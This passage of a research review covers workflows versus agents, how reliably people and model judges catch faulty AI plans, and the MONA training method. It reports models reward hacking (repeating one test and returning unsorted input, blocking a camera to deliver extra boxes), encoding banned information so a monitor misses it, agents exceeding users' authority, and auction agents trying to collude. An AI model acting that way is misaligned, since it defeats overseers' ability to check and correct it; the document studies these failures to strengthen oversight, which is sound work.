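### The bitter lesson

Brilliantov and colleagues connect their results to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and general methods based on search and learning overtook these programs. Sutton attributed this to computation getting steadily cheaper, because general methods improve as they use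 more of it, while built-in knowledge does not.

Agentless fits this account well. It narrows the search from file to function to line, following a programmer's idea of how to find a bug. This helps a model that is worse than the programmer at deciding where to look next but holds back one that is better. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) similarly argues that harnesses in general tend to get simpler as models acquire the abilities the harnesses used to supply, so investments in them lose value quickly.

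However, hand-built structure and general methods overlap. Agentless also relied on computation, generating 40 patches and testing them all. General methods also need something to learn from or search against, such as the result of a chess game or a software test, and long-range policy forecasting has no equivalent. Sutton's argument is about performance, but a bank may also have to prove that it checked a customer's identity before lending money, and a higher average score doesn't help with that.

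### When predictability is worth more than a higher score

A business might choose a workflow over a more accurate agent if the workflow's failures cost less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop receives 1,000 refund requests. An agent handles 97% correctly. Of its 30 failures, 15 are wrong payouts that cost $200 each and 15 go to a clerk at $10 each, for a total of $3,150. A workflow handles only 93% correctly, but it sends all 70 failures to the clerk, for a total of $700.

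Salesforce, which sells software for customer service and sales, moved back towards scripted steps for a similar reason. In earlier versions of its agent platform, Agentforce, a model chose every action during the conversation. Salesforce says the same request could take different routes, which made workflows hard to test and audit. It also says that agents followed instructions about 95% of the time, and that most companies would not accept a 5% failure rate on tasks such as order returns. In October 2025, *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) announced a language in which developers write some steps as code and leave others to the model. The language became generally available in February 2026.

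Salesforce gives the example of a bank transfer. The script collects the account details and the amount, and code checks the amount against a limit. The transfer action does not appear among the model's tools until a variable records that these checks have passed, so the model can't call it before then. The guarantee depends on code setting that variable, and Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set it.

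*Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* relays a report that a Salesforce executive said the company had trusted language models more a year earlier. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, disputed that reading but said that models reason less consistently as processes get more complex, and that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. These are a vendor's explanations for its own product, not a controlled comparison. Salesforce expects to loosen the scripts as agents prove reliable. Better models could remove the worry about consistency, but a regulator might still want a fixed procedure to inspect.

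### Written procedures in a prompt or in code

A company could also put its whole procedure in the model's prompt and trust the model to follow it. Two experiments in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about this approach.

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated customer conversations about travel, video-call problems and insurance claims. The model either had the full procedure in its prompt or received it one step at a time from a program. With the program, it failed in 24% of travel conversations, 9% of video-call conversations and 17% of insurance conversations, compared with 11.5%, 0.5% and 5% with the full prompt. The full prompt cost 30 to 40% more per conversation. Language models did the grading, but a second one from another company also rated the full-prompt version more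 accurate and consistent.

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested older models in 703 simulated conversations and found that they followed procedures better when code controlled the steps than when they had only a prompt. GPT-4o's score for following the procedure rose from 0.564 with a prompt to 0.717 with code. The two versions scored almost the same when everything went smoothly, but when a tool failed, the prompt version scored 0.511 and the code version 0.857, because the model with only a prompt often carried on despite the failure. The paper reports that contact centres use the code-controlled design for more than 6,000 calls a day.

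Dennis and colleagues' program had a model choose each branch, whereas Balaji and colleagues' program chose by applying a rule to a tool's output, such as whether a risk rating was acceptable. When the model chose wrongly, for example by misclassifying an insurance claim, the program went on to the wrong questions and then the wrong decision on coverage. Balaji and colleagues also scored more strictly, giving zero for any missing, extra or misplaced tool call. Dennis and colleagues' conversations used no external tools, so their result doesn't show how the newer model would have handled a tool failure.

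*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a mixed design in which code stores the state of each request, but a model reads the procedure and updates that state, so the stored record is reliable only if the model's updates are.

Newer models don't always follow procedures better. *SOP-Bench* (2025) contains more than 2,000 tasks based on procedures that experts wrote for 12 business fields. When the agent alternated between reasoning and acting, the Claude 4 models did better than the later Claude 4.5 models, with Claude 4 Opus completing 72.4% of the tasks. *SOPBench* (2025), a separate benchmark, uses programs to check whether an agent followed the required routine, because most earlier benchmarks graded only whether it finished the task. A lending agent, for example, can skip the risk assessment and still give the customer a loan.

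Training can remove the external program altogether. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) describes generating example conversations with a program, then training a model on them to follow the procedure without instructions. People still wrote the procedure, but no code enforces it.

### How a fixed workflow breaks

A workflow can fail when an input violates an assumption that its engineers never wrote down. Suppose one of the 40 blood-pressure papers reports a crossover trial, in which 50 patients each take the drug for one period and a placebo for another. The engineers assumed that every trial would have two separate groups. The paper passes the screening because a crossover trial is randomised. The extraction step then correctly copies an average difference of 4 mmHg between the treatments and a standard deviation of 12 mmHg for each.

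The pooling step then applies the formula for two separate groups of 50, which gives a standard error of 12 × √(2/50) = 2.4 and a 95% interval from a fall of 8.7 to a rise of 0.7. But each patient's two readings are related. If their correlation is 0.7, the standard error should be 12 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)/50), or about 1.3, and the interval runs from a fall of 6.6 to a fall of 1.4. The workflow therefore recorded the result as unclear, although the trial found good evidence that the drug works.

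Someone who checked each step against its instructions would find nothing wrong. The copied numbers match the paper and the arithmetic is right, but no step includes checking whether the same patients took both treatments. An agent that read the word "crossover" could have changed the formula, but it might not have. Engineers can add a step for crossover trials once they know about the problem, but they then have one more rule to maintain.

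Agentless had a similar weakness. Its first stage kept the right file in only 81.67% of problems, and in the rest the program still wrote patches and chose among them. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that, unlike an agent, the fixed sequence can't go back and look for the fault elsewhere when patches fail their tests.

The tests could also lead the program to choose a wrong patch. Xia and colleagues' program, Agentless, produced a test that appeared to reproduce the bug for 213 of the 300 problems, but only 94 of those tests accepted the developers' own fix. With any of the other 119, a wrong patch that passed the test could eliminate a correct one that failed it. Agentless reduced this risk by running the project's existing tests first and by ignoring the new test if every patch failed it.

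Even a check that appears in the script may never run. In Agent Script, developers can place checks in a block that runs after the model has finished. Salesforce warns that the platform can skip this block if an action is set to let the model show its result directly to the user. The check can then be missed even if every step that did run was correct. Salesforce advises developers to put any essential check at the start of the next stage instead.

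## Do people and overseer models catch faults in the plans they approve?

The workflow in the last section mishandled a crossover trial because its engineers had never thought of one. A model that looks through the 40 papers before proposing a plan can include a step for that trial, and the doctor can read the plan before any work starts. The doctor's approval determines only whether the run goes ahead and isn't used to train the model. Whether approval makes the answer more reliable depends on how often reviewers notice a faulty plan and how often their changes damage a sound one.

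### From proposal to acceptance

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft in which a user approves a plan before a team of agents carries it out. An orchestrator writes the plan as a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. If the user asks for a spreadsheet of recent papers on a topic, the orchestrator assigns a web-browsing agent to find the papers and a coding agent to turn them into a file.

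The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message, request a new plan or accept the plan as it stands. The orchestrator updates the plan after each change, and nothing runs until the user presses or types "Accept". The orchestrator then works through the steps, checking in every round whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan no longer works, the orchestrator writes another and asks the user to approve that one too.

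Magentic-UI therefore asks the user to approve a plan again only when the orchestrator decides it needs a new one. An agent that carries out a step in an unexpected way doesn't trigger another request. The system separately asks the user before an agent does something irreversible, such as uploading a file.

Mozannar and colleagues expected approval to help partly because users know things that the agents don't. For example, a plan to buy a laptop charger from Amazon looks reasonable unless the user knows that only the manufacturer's site sells the official one. They tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of research tasks, with a language model playing the user. The agents, which used GPT-4o, answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on their own and 42.6% with a stronger model, o4-mini, as the simulated user. They answered 51.9% correctly when the simulated user was GPT-4o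 with access to a human-written plan for each question, so knowledge of the task helped more than a stronger model did.

These gains don't show what plan approval contributed, because besides reviewing plans, the simulated users helped when the agents got stuck and answered the question themselves when the agents gave no answer. The user with the human-written plans supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, which could account for most of the roughly 22-point gain. It also revealed the correct answer in 6% of the tasks that the agents did answer.

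Twelve real users tried the system for an hour each. They often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. One said they were "generally quite lenient on the plans" because they lacked a clear idea of how the system worked. Three complained that the system had not applied their changes, and three found it excessive to have to approve the result after requesting a change.

### Plans that looked fine

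Testing whether reviewers notice faults requires knowing which plans are faulty. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people, recruited online, who used an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5. The assistant wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and carried it out in a simulated environment. Half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the other half could not. Within each half, some participants could correct the assistant's actions one at a time, while for others the assistant ran without supervision, which made four groups of about 60.

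Each participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5, and counted a participant's trust as matching the plan's quality if the participant trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted one graded lower. Three of the six original plans had flaws. In the currency task, for example, the plan put the user's two exchanges into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange unless someone split the step.

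| Task | Original plan | Trust matched plan quality | Correct result without plan editing | Correct result with plan editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 10–13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21% | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 80–97% | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 82–90% | 91–98% | 90–92% |
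| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 75–85% | 6–23% | 3–22% |

*Ranges show the lowest and highest figures among the groups.*

Overall, participants' trust in a plan matched its quality about half the time. Someone who trusted every original plan would have done equally well, since half of them were sound. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Editing didn't improve the plans on average. Mean quality was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 to 3.7 with it. In the currency task, which always failed without editing, 10 to 13% of runs succeeded with it. But editing lowered the average quality of all three sound plans, and in the alarm task this led to significantly worse results. Across all six tasks, the four groups did not differ significantly in how often the assistant got the right result. Participants who could edit plans were less confident in them and found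 the work more demanding.

Some of the mismatched trust was more reasonable than it looks from the scores. The credit card plan received a 3, but it produced the right result in about three quarters of the runs where nobody could edit it. The three flawed plans were also for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of the task. Participants could earn five pence for a good plan and risked no money of their own.

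Even a perfect plan reviewer can't catch errors the assistant makes while carrying out the plan. For the trip to Japan, the assistant had a sound plan but often chose an itinerary that contradicted the request. Participants who could correct individual actions got the right result in 22 to 23% of cases, compared with 3 to 6% for those who couldn't. Over the whole study, the assistant failed on 235 of the 717 occasions when it had a top-graded plan.

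### Fewer faults to find

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models write much better plans. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' plans for the same 200 tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the system could not read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced five.

Better planners leave less for a reviewer to fix, but more sound plans for a reviewer to spoil. Let *d* again be the probability that a proposed plan has a structure error. Suppose the reviewer finds and repairs a faulty plan with probability *c* and spoils a sound one with probability *s*. After review, the probability of a structure error is

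*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)*s*,

which is an improvement only if *dc* is greater than (1 − *d*)*s*. Take *c* = 0.1, which is roughly how often editing rescued the currency task. If a quarter of plans are faulty, about the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, review helps as long as people spoil fewer than 3.3% of the sound plans. At GPT-5-mini's rate of 2.5%, they would have to spoil fewer than 0.26%. A reviewer who can only accept or reject can't spoil anything, but each mistaken rejection still costs time.

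He, Kim and colleagues also watched 13 people from an industrial research lab repair plans that could contain errors. Each person worked on eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born. The system showed the plan as a diagram of linked steps. In one session, participants could change steps and links by hand, or write feedback on the whole plan and let the model rewrite it. In the other, they could also give feedback on a selected part and have the model merge or split steps.

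The extra tools reduced mental effort but did not produce better plans. Participants reached the right answer in 37 of 52 tasks with the basic tools and 33 of 52 with the full set, a difference too small to mean much with 13 people. With either set of tools, people whose only job was to fix the plan still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Most of their plans contained all the essential steps, so many of these errors probably came from details or from execution.

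Participants typically made a written request for a large change and then repaired the details by hand. Of their 178 written messages, 169 told the model what to do, such as splitting a step, and only nine described a problem. One participant compared asking for a complete rewrite to "rolling a dice". Ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures as a guide.

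Early in the sessions, participants often recalculated numbers or looked at intermediate results, but later they tended to accept whatever looked plausible. He, Kim and colleagues attribute this decline in checking to fatigue. They observed the decline but did not measure it, so its size is unknown. It occurred even though participants had described themselves as fairly careful checkers of AI output.

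The same paper includes a benchmark of 1,150 broken plans, made by damaging 200 sound plans in known ways, such as removing a step. GPT-4o received an instruction describing each repair, so the benchmark measures whether a model can carry out a correction, not whether anyone notices that the plan needs one. On arithmetic problems, plans that the model rewrote as a whole led to the right answer 84% of the time. When the model received only the part that needed changing, the figure was 54.5%, and for adding a missing step it was only 13%. A doctor who notices that a plan has no step for linking duplicate reports, and asks for one, should therefore read the new plan as carefully as the old one.

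### Reviewing plans from current coding agents

Developers who use current coding agents often review plans quickly. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply let plans through, and five had accepted plans that they didn't fully understand. They often had a reason, such as being able to undo the change or intending to inspect the code afterwards. One developer spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line.

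Careful reading doesn't always reveal a plan's faults either. One interviewee described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction mentioned only deep in another team's documentation. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". A reviewer who doesn't know about such a constraint can't tell from the plan that it has been left out.

Felder and colleagues built a review tool, Waypoint, to make these gaps easier to see. It lists a plan's assumptions with the evidence for each, shows what the agent could not inspect, and lets developers comment on particular passages. Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

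With Waypoint, the developers and agents spent 18 minutes on review and revision, compared with eight in the ordinary mode. The developers asked for tests or evidence 20 times, compared with six, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with seven. They also felt more ready to let the agent proceed, but this may not have come from better understanding, because they did not score significantly better on a short quiz about the code and their plan. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement in scores.

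The agents then implemented all 32 plans, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour. Sixteen runs without a plan also passed, so plan review had no failures of the tested kind to prevent on these features. The tests did not cover everything, and one implementation passed despite leaving out the planned web and mobile changes. Because Felder and colleagues planted no faults in the plans, their study does not measure how many the developers would have caught.

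### Rejection rates and detection rates

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic published these figures in August, when it announced that an automatic classifier would replace permission prompts by default for many Claude Code users.

A rejection rate doesn't show how many faults people catch, so it can't establish that they review plans well and permission requests badly. If one plan in ten were faulty, users could reach a 39% rejection rate by catching every faulty plan and rejecting 32% of the sound ones, or by catching no faulty plans and rejecting 43% of the sound ones. People have many reasons to reject a sound plan, such as wanting a smaller change or realising as they read it that they forgot to mention something.

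A low rejection rate is just as ambiguous. If only 1% of permission requests are dangerous, someone who rejects 3% of all requests could be catching every dangerous one. Felder and colleagues mention that engineers approved 82% of plans in another coding system, HULA. That may mean its plans were better, its users less careful, or its tasks easier to describe.

Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous permission requests. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

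The classifier let through only six of the commands that the testers rejected, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than developers whose own databases were at risk. Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the alternative. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a less favourable figure from real use. The classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee had asked for. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. On 10,000 ordinary actions, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The post advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier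 on high-stakes infrastructure.

Neither the testers' 13.6% nor the classifier's 89% can be applied directly to plans. Faulty plans should be harder to catch, because a plan can be wrong by leaving out a step, while the danger of a command that deletes a database is visible in the command itself. But fatigue should matter less, because a person may read only one plan for a task that produces dozens of permission prompts. The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and a plan that counts each blood-pressure trial four times doesn't fit any of those categories.

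Reviewers have an easier starting point when a run has already failed, because they know there is a fault to look for. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025) gave 14 people a tool for rewinding a team of agents, editing a message and seeing what happened next. The participants diagnosed runs that had ended in wrong answers, and their fixes included adding detail to instructions and changing the agents' plan. To find the faults, they had to search two traces, one of 71 messages and one of 90, each more than 6,000 words long. Someone approving a plan has much less to read, since a typical Magentic-UI plan in the GAIA tests had two steps, but has no wrong answer to show that there is a fault.

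### Checking plans by rule

In LLM-Modulo, which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, a language model suggests a plan, external verifiers check it for violations, and the model tries again using their criticism. A study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju drew on this idea but used people as the verifiers. Participants often trusted flawed plans, which suggests that people are a poor substitute for a program that applies every rule every time.

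A basic verifier simulates the plan. The one in *LexiCon* (2025), a planning benchmark, applies each action in turn from the initial situation. It marks the plan invalid if an action is impossible at that point or if the goal has not been reached at the end. VeriPlan, which *GNNVerifier* (2026) uses for comparison, checks a plan against explicit constraints and uses any violations to guide a correction.

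For the drug review, one rule might be that pooling requires a list of distinct trials, which only the linking step can produce. A verifier with this rule would reject every plan that leaves out the linking step, however convincing the plan looked. But a statistician has to write the rule first. A plan that ignores crossover trials would still pass if no rule mentioned them, which is how the engineered workflow failed too. Unlike the workflow, a verifier leaves the model free to propose any plan that satisfies the rules, so engineers don't have to choose the steps.

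### Models that judge plans

Language models have become very good at judging plans when the problem states all the rules. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) asked two models whether plans for formal problems, described in ordinary language, were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-4o rejected 32% of the valid plans but accepted about 3% of the invalid ones. Most of its mistakes were rejections of valid plans, which would have wasted a user's time. GPT-5 made each kind of mistake less than 1% of the time.

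Ramani and colleagues also tried to get a stronger guarantee by having the models translate each plan into a formal description, which a separate program then checked. This lowered accuracy to 95.9% with GPT-5 and 52.1% with GPT-4o, not counting the 6.9% and 34.6% of cases, respectively, without a usable result. The checking program was reliable but the translations were not, and some of GPT-5's passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. In those cases the proof was about a slightly different plan, and someone would have to compare the two plans to notice the difference.

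The doctor's request doesn't include every rule a reviewer needs. For example, the reviewer has to know already that four papers may describe the same trial. For open-ended tasks like this, developers usually give a judge model general criteria. In an example from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), the judge scores a plan from 0 to 3, regardless of how well the agent carried it out. A plan can get a 3 only if every step is necessary and possible with the available tools. The example also describes faults, such as a revised plan that is identical to the original even though the tools had failed in between.

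*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) describes a loop in which a judge model flags actions in a plan if they seem redundant, irrelevant or contradictory. The planner revises the plan until the judge flags nothing more or the loop reaches a set limit. These flags apply to steps already in the plan, whereas the fault in the drug review was a missing step. A plan that reaches the limit may still contain flagged actions, so engineers have to decide whether it counts as approved.

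In a small test on more realistic faults, a strong model reviewer did much worse than GPT-5 had on formal problems. He, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review the 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. The revised plans led to the right answer in 20 cases when GPT-5.4 gave feedback on the whole plan, but in only one case when it had to pick out the faulty part and comment on that alone. Many of the plans had several connected faults, so repairing one part was rarely enough.

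Each of those 20 successes required a useful review, a correct revision and a successful run, so GPT-5.4 may have found faults in many more than 20 plans. Results were much better for arithmetic (16 of 26 right) than for questions that needed web searches (4 of 25). Every plan was faulty, so the test didn't measure how often the reviewer would object to a sound one.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

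A model reviewer is least useful when it shares the planner's misunderstanding. If a model treats every paper as reporting a different trial, a second copy of it will probably approve a plan that does the same. *The Default Trap* (2026), which evaluates plans for agents that use tools, used the same model to write plans and, in separate calls, to review the results. It warns that this allows correlated errors but doesn't measure how often the errors coincide. It also used fixed programmatic checks, which don't depend on the model's judgement.

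Misunderstandings shared by the planner and its reviewer could greatly increase the number of faulty plans that are approved. Suppose that 5% of plans are faulty, and that a reviewer misses 10% of the faults that researchers plant to test it. If it missed the same share of the planner's own faults, 0.5% of all plans would be both faulty and approved. But if half of the planner's faults came from misunderstandings that the reviewer shares, and it missed all of those and a tenth of the rest, the figure would be 2.75%. The test would not reveal this, because the planted faults did not come from the planner's misunderstandings. A different reviewer model might share fewer of them, but only a test on the planner's own faults could show that.

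A planner's explanations can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent can't argue that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool output, the classifier did worse on the test of agents that had exceeded their authority.

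This protection is harder to apply to plans, because a plan is itself something the agent has written. Engineers could show the reviewer only the steps and leave out the reasons for them, but then the reviewer couldn't see what the plan takes for granted, which Waypoint is meant to reveal. Felder and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right, while sources could help people judge when to rely on it. Their tool therefore has the agent name the file behind each assumption it bases on the code, and the developer can open that file with one click.

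## What changes when an overseer's approval trains the model?

When a doctor approves a model's plan at run time, the approval affects only that run. If developers also train the model on the doctor's verdict, it affects every plan the model writes later. The model becomes more likely to write plans like those the doctor accepted, including ones with faults the doctor missed. If developers later let the model run without a reviewer, the doctor's past verdicts will still influence its plans, but no one will approve each new plan.

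The damage a missed fault does depends on what else trains the planner. Suppose the plan for the blood-pressure review has to list ten checks for the final answer, and the answer's grade is the share of checks it passes. A plan could list checks that almost any answer would pass, such as whether the lower end of the interval is below the upper end. Each check is correct, and the doctor sees nothing wrong. Say that of 100 plans at the start of training, 90 are sound, eight have faults that the doctor notices, and two have easy checks like these.

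At run time the doctor rejects the eight, so two of the 92 approved plans (2.2%) are faulty. Training on approval alone removes the eight and leaves the rest in the same proportion, because the doctor likes them equally. But the faulty plans check answers less strictly, so their answers get better grades. If those grades also reward the plan, faulty plans gain on sound ones throughout training. If each round doubles their number relative to sound plans, they make up 59% of approved plans after six rounds. By then the doctor's approval rate has risen from 92% to nearly 100%.

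Reinforcement learning normally passes later rewards back to earlier steps, which is how a chess program learns that giving up a piece can win the game. In the same way, a model can learn to use an early step to set up an undeserved reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking* when the reward depends on at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, a model might write lazy checks and then a careless answer that passes them. The checks earn nothing until an answer passes them, and the answer would fail good checks. *MONA* points out that rewarding the steps as well doesn't prevent this, because it trains the model to follow a process that looks good and also earns a high final reward.

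### From approval-directed agents to MONA

In 2014, Paul Christiano described an *approval-directed agent*, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. At chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if other moves were more likely to win.

This limits the agent to actions whose merit both it and the overseer can recognise, but Christiano expected mistakes in setting up such an agent to do less harm. A careless overseer would produce a careless agent, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide the problem. He proposed starting with a simple agent and overseer and strengthening both together so that the overseer could keep up.

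Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It changes what training maximises. At each step *t*, ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the action with the highest expected value of

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …, up to the end of the run.

Here *r*ₜ is the reward for step *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The trouble with lazy checks comes from the later terms. Setting γ to 0 removes them, so that the model maximises only

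*r*ₜ.

This is the myopic part. On its own it would usually produce a poor planner, because a plan earns little until someone carries it out. MONA therefore adds an approval reward, *A*ₜ, which is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The model now maximises

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ.

Suppose the doctor scores a sound plan and a lazy plan 0.8 each, and their answers later earn 0.6 and 1.0. With γ = 1, ordinary training adds the scores, giving 1.4 for the sound plan and 1.8 for the lazy one, so it favours the lazy plan. Even if the doctor noticed that the checks were weak and marked the lazy plan down to 0.7, its total would still be higher, at 1.7. MONA compares only the doctor's scores, so it favours neither plan if they tie and favours the sound plan if the doctor scores it even slightly higher.

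Developers can still grade final results under MONA. The grade for the answer trains the step that wrote the answer, but no earlier step.

In principle, a model trained this way can outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if *A*ₜ is the total reward an expert would go on to earn after the action, perfect optimisation gives a policy at least as good as the expert's, and an optimal policy if the expert's is optimal. This is because the model picks, at each step, the action that would leave the expert in the best position to finish the task.

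These proofs measure performance by the environment's own reward. If that reward has a loophole, an optimal expert would use it, and approval based on that expert's prospects would teach the model to do the same. To avoid this, the overseer has to forecast progress towards what people want rather than towards a high reward.

### What the theorem on incentives rules out

The main theoretical result, Theorem 3.1, concerns *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. To find these incentives, one draws a diagram of causes and effects and looks for a path from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the choice of that action.

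Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a plan can affect every later reward through the later states of the task, so the model has an incentive to control those states. Under MONA, later rewards don't count when the model chooses the plan, so it has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

The theorem does not rule out influence over the approval itself, so a model still gains by making a plan look better to the doctor than it is. A model with no incentive to set up a later hack might also do so by chance, or because earlier training had given it goals of its own.

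The theorem also doesn't guarantee that safety changes predictably with the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. Similarly, an agent with a short horizon can stumble into a long hack if the first steps happen to be rewarded within that horizon. They argue, plausibly but without proof, that stumbling into a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one.

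### A model that writes its own tests

The clearest experiment closely resembles the lazy checks in the drug review. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, on simple Python problems. In the first step, the model read a problem and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output that correct code should give. In the second step, it saw the problem and its own tests and wrote the code.

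An untrained copy of the same model graded the tests. A test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The grader did not check whether the tests covered the problem. The code scored between 0 and 1 for the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The code score counted ten times as much as the test score.

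MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the code score also trained the step that wrote the tests. Gemini could already solve such problems, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions made fewer obvious mistakes. But on a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a string, the ordinarily trained model tested only single words and an empty string. The MONA model's tests included whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.

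By about 500 steps, the model given ordinary training had learned to hack the task. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it used an even simpler hack, repeating one test and returning a constant. The model trained with MONA sorted the list by calling Python's sorting function.

The ordinarily trained model earned the higher reward during training, but MONA scored higher on separate tests that neither model had written. Farquhar and colleagues trained each version ten times and confirmed that both tried the hack during training, so MONA did not succeed merely because it never encountered the hack.

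The grader did not penalize the hack, because it gives full marks to ten copies of a valid, correct test, just as it does to ten varied tests. MONA therefore did not reward variety. It removed the incentive to write repetitive tests, and the model kept its existing tendency to write varied ones. Training with this grader would not have taught variety to a model that started out writing repetitive tests. The length penalty probably also encouraged the hack, since returning the list takes fewer characters than sorting it.

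In another experiment, on loan applications, a model was supposed to ignore certain information. Ordinary training taught it to pass that information from one step to the next in a form that a monitor missed, but MONA did not.

### Longer horizons and worse forecasts

The language-model experiments had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues studied longer tasks in a toy world called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves on a grid, usually four squares by four, and can push two boxes. It earns a reward of 1 for each box that falls into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the run when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in.

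The experiment imitated an overseer with good foresight by finding the best policy for a reward that penalised the second box, then using that policy's expected future reward as approval. It then varied the horizon, which is the number of steps over which training counts reward. A horizon of one step is MONA, and a horizon of 50 covers the whole run.

With perfect approval, the one-step agent delivered a single box and did not block the camera. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead gains nothing from blocking it, because the extra reward comes after its horizon ends.

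Random noise in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable at the task. A somewhat longer horizon helped, because the agent could then use real rewards to make up for errors in the approval. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon length gave strong performance without the hack. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

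Longer horizons remained safe when the agent needed two or three boxes to block the view, because the hack then took more steps. A developer could use this only by knowing how many steps the shortest hack takes, which is usually unknown.

MONA also removed a hack that an agent had already learned. An agent that always blocked the camera learned to deliver one box when trained with perfect approval, in about as many training steps as an agent trained from scratch. This suggests that the changed incentives mattered, not just which strategies the agent happened to try.

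These environments were built to contain a hack that ordinary training could find. Farquhar and colleagues also report an environment where ordinary training didn't settle on the hack. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the hack was to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried signalling to each other, sometimes through the size of a bid, but always went back to competing. Stable cooperation may have been too hard to learn because the runs were long and both agents were learning at once.

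### Why simulated outcomes brought the problem back

An overseer who can't easily predict whether a plan will work might prefer to test it. For the drug review, developers could give each proposed plan to a fixed copy of the model, have it finish the review, and use the grade of its answer as the approval score. Training would then give the planner no incentive to cooperate with its own later steps, because those steps would not affect its reward.

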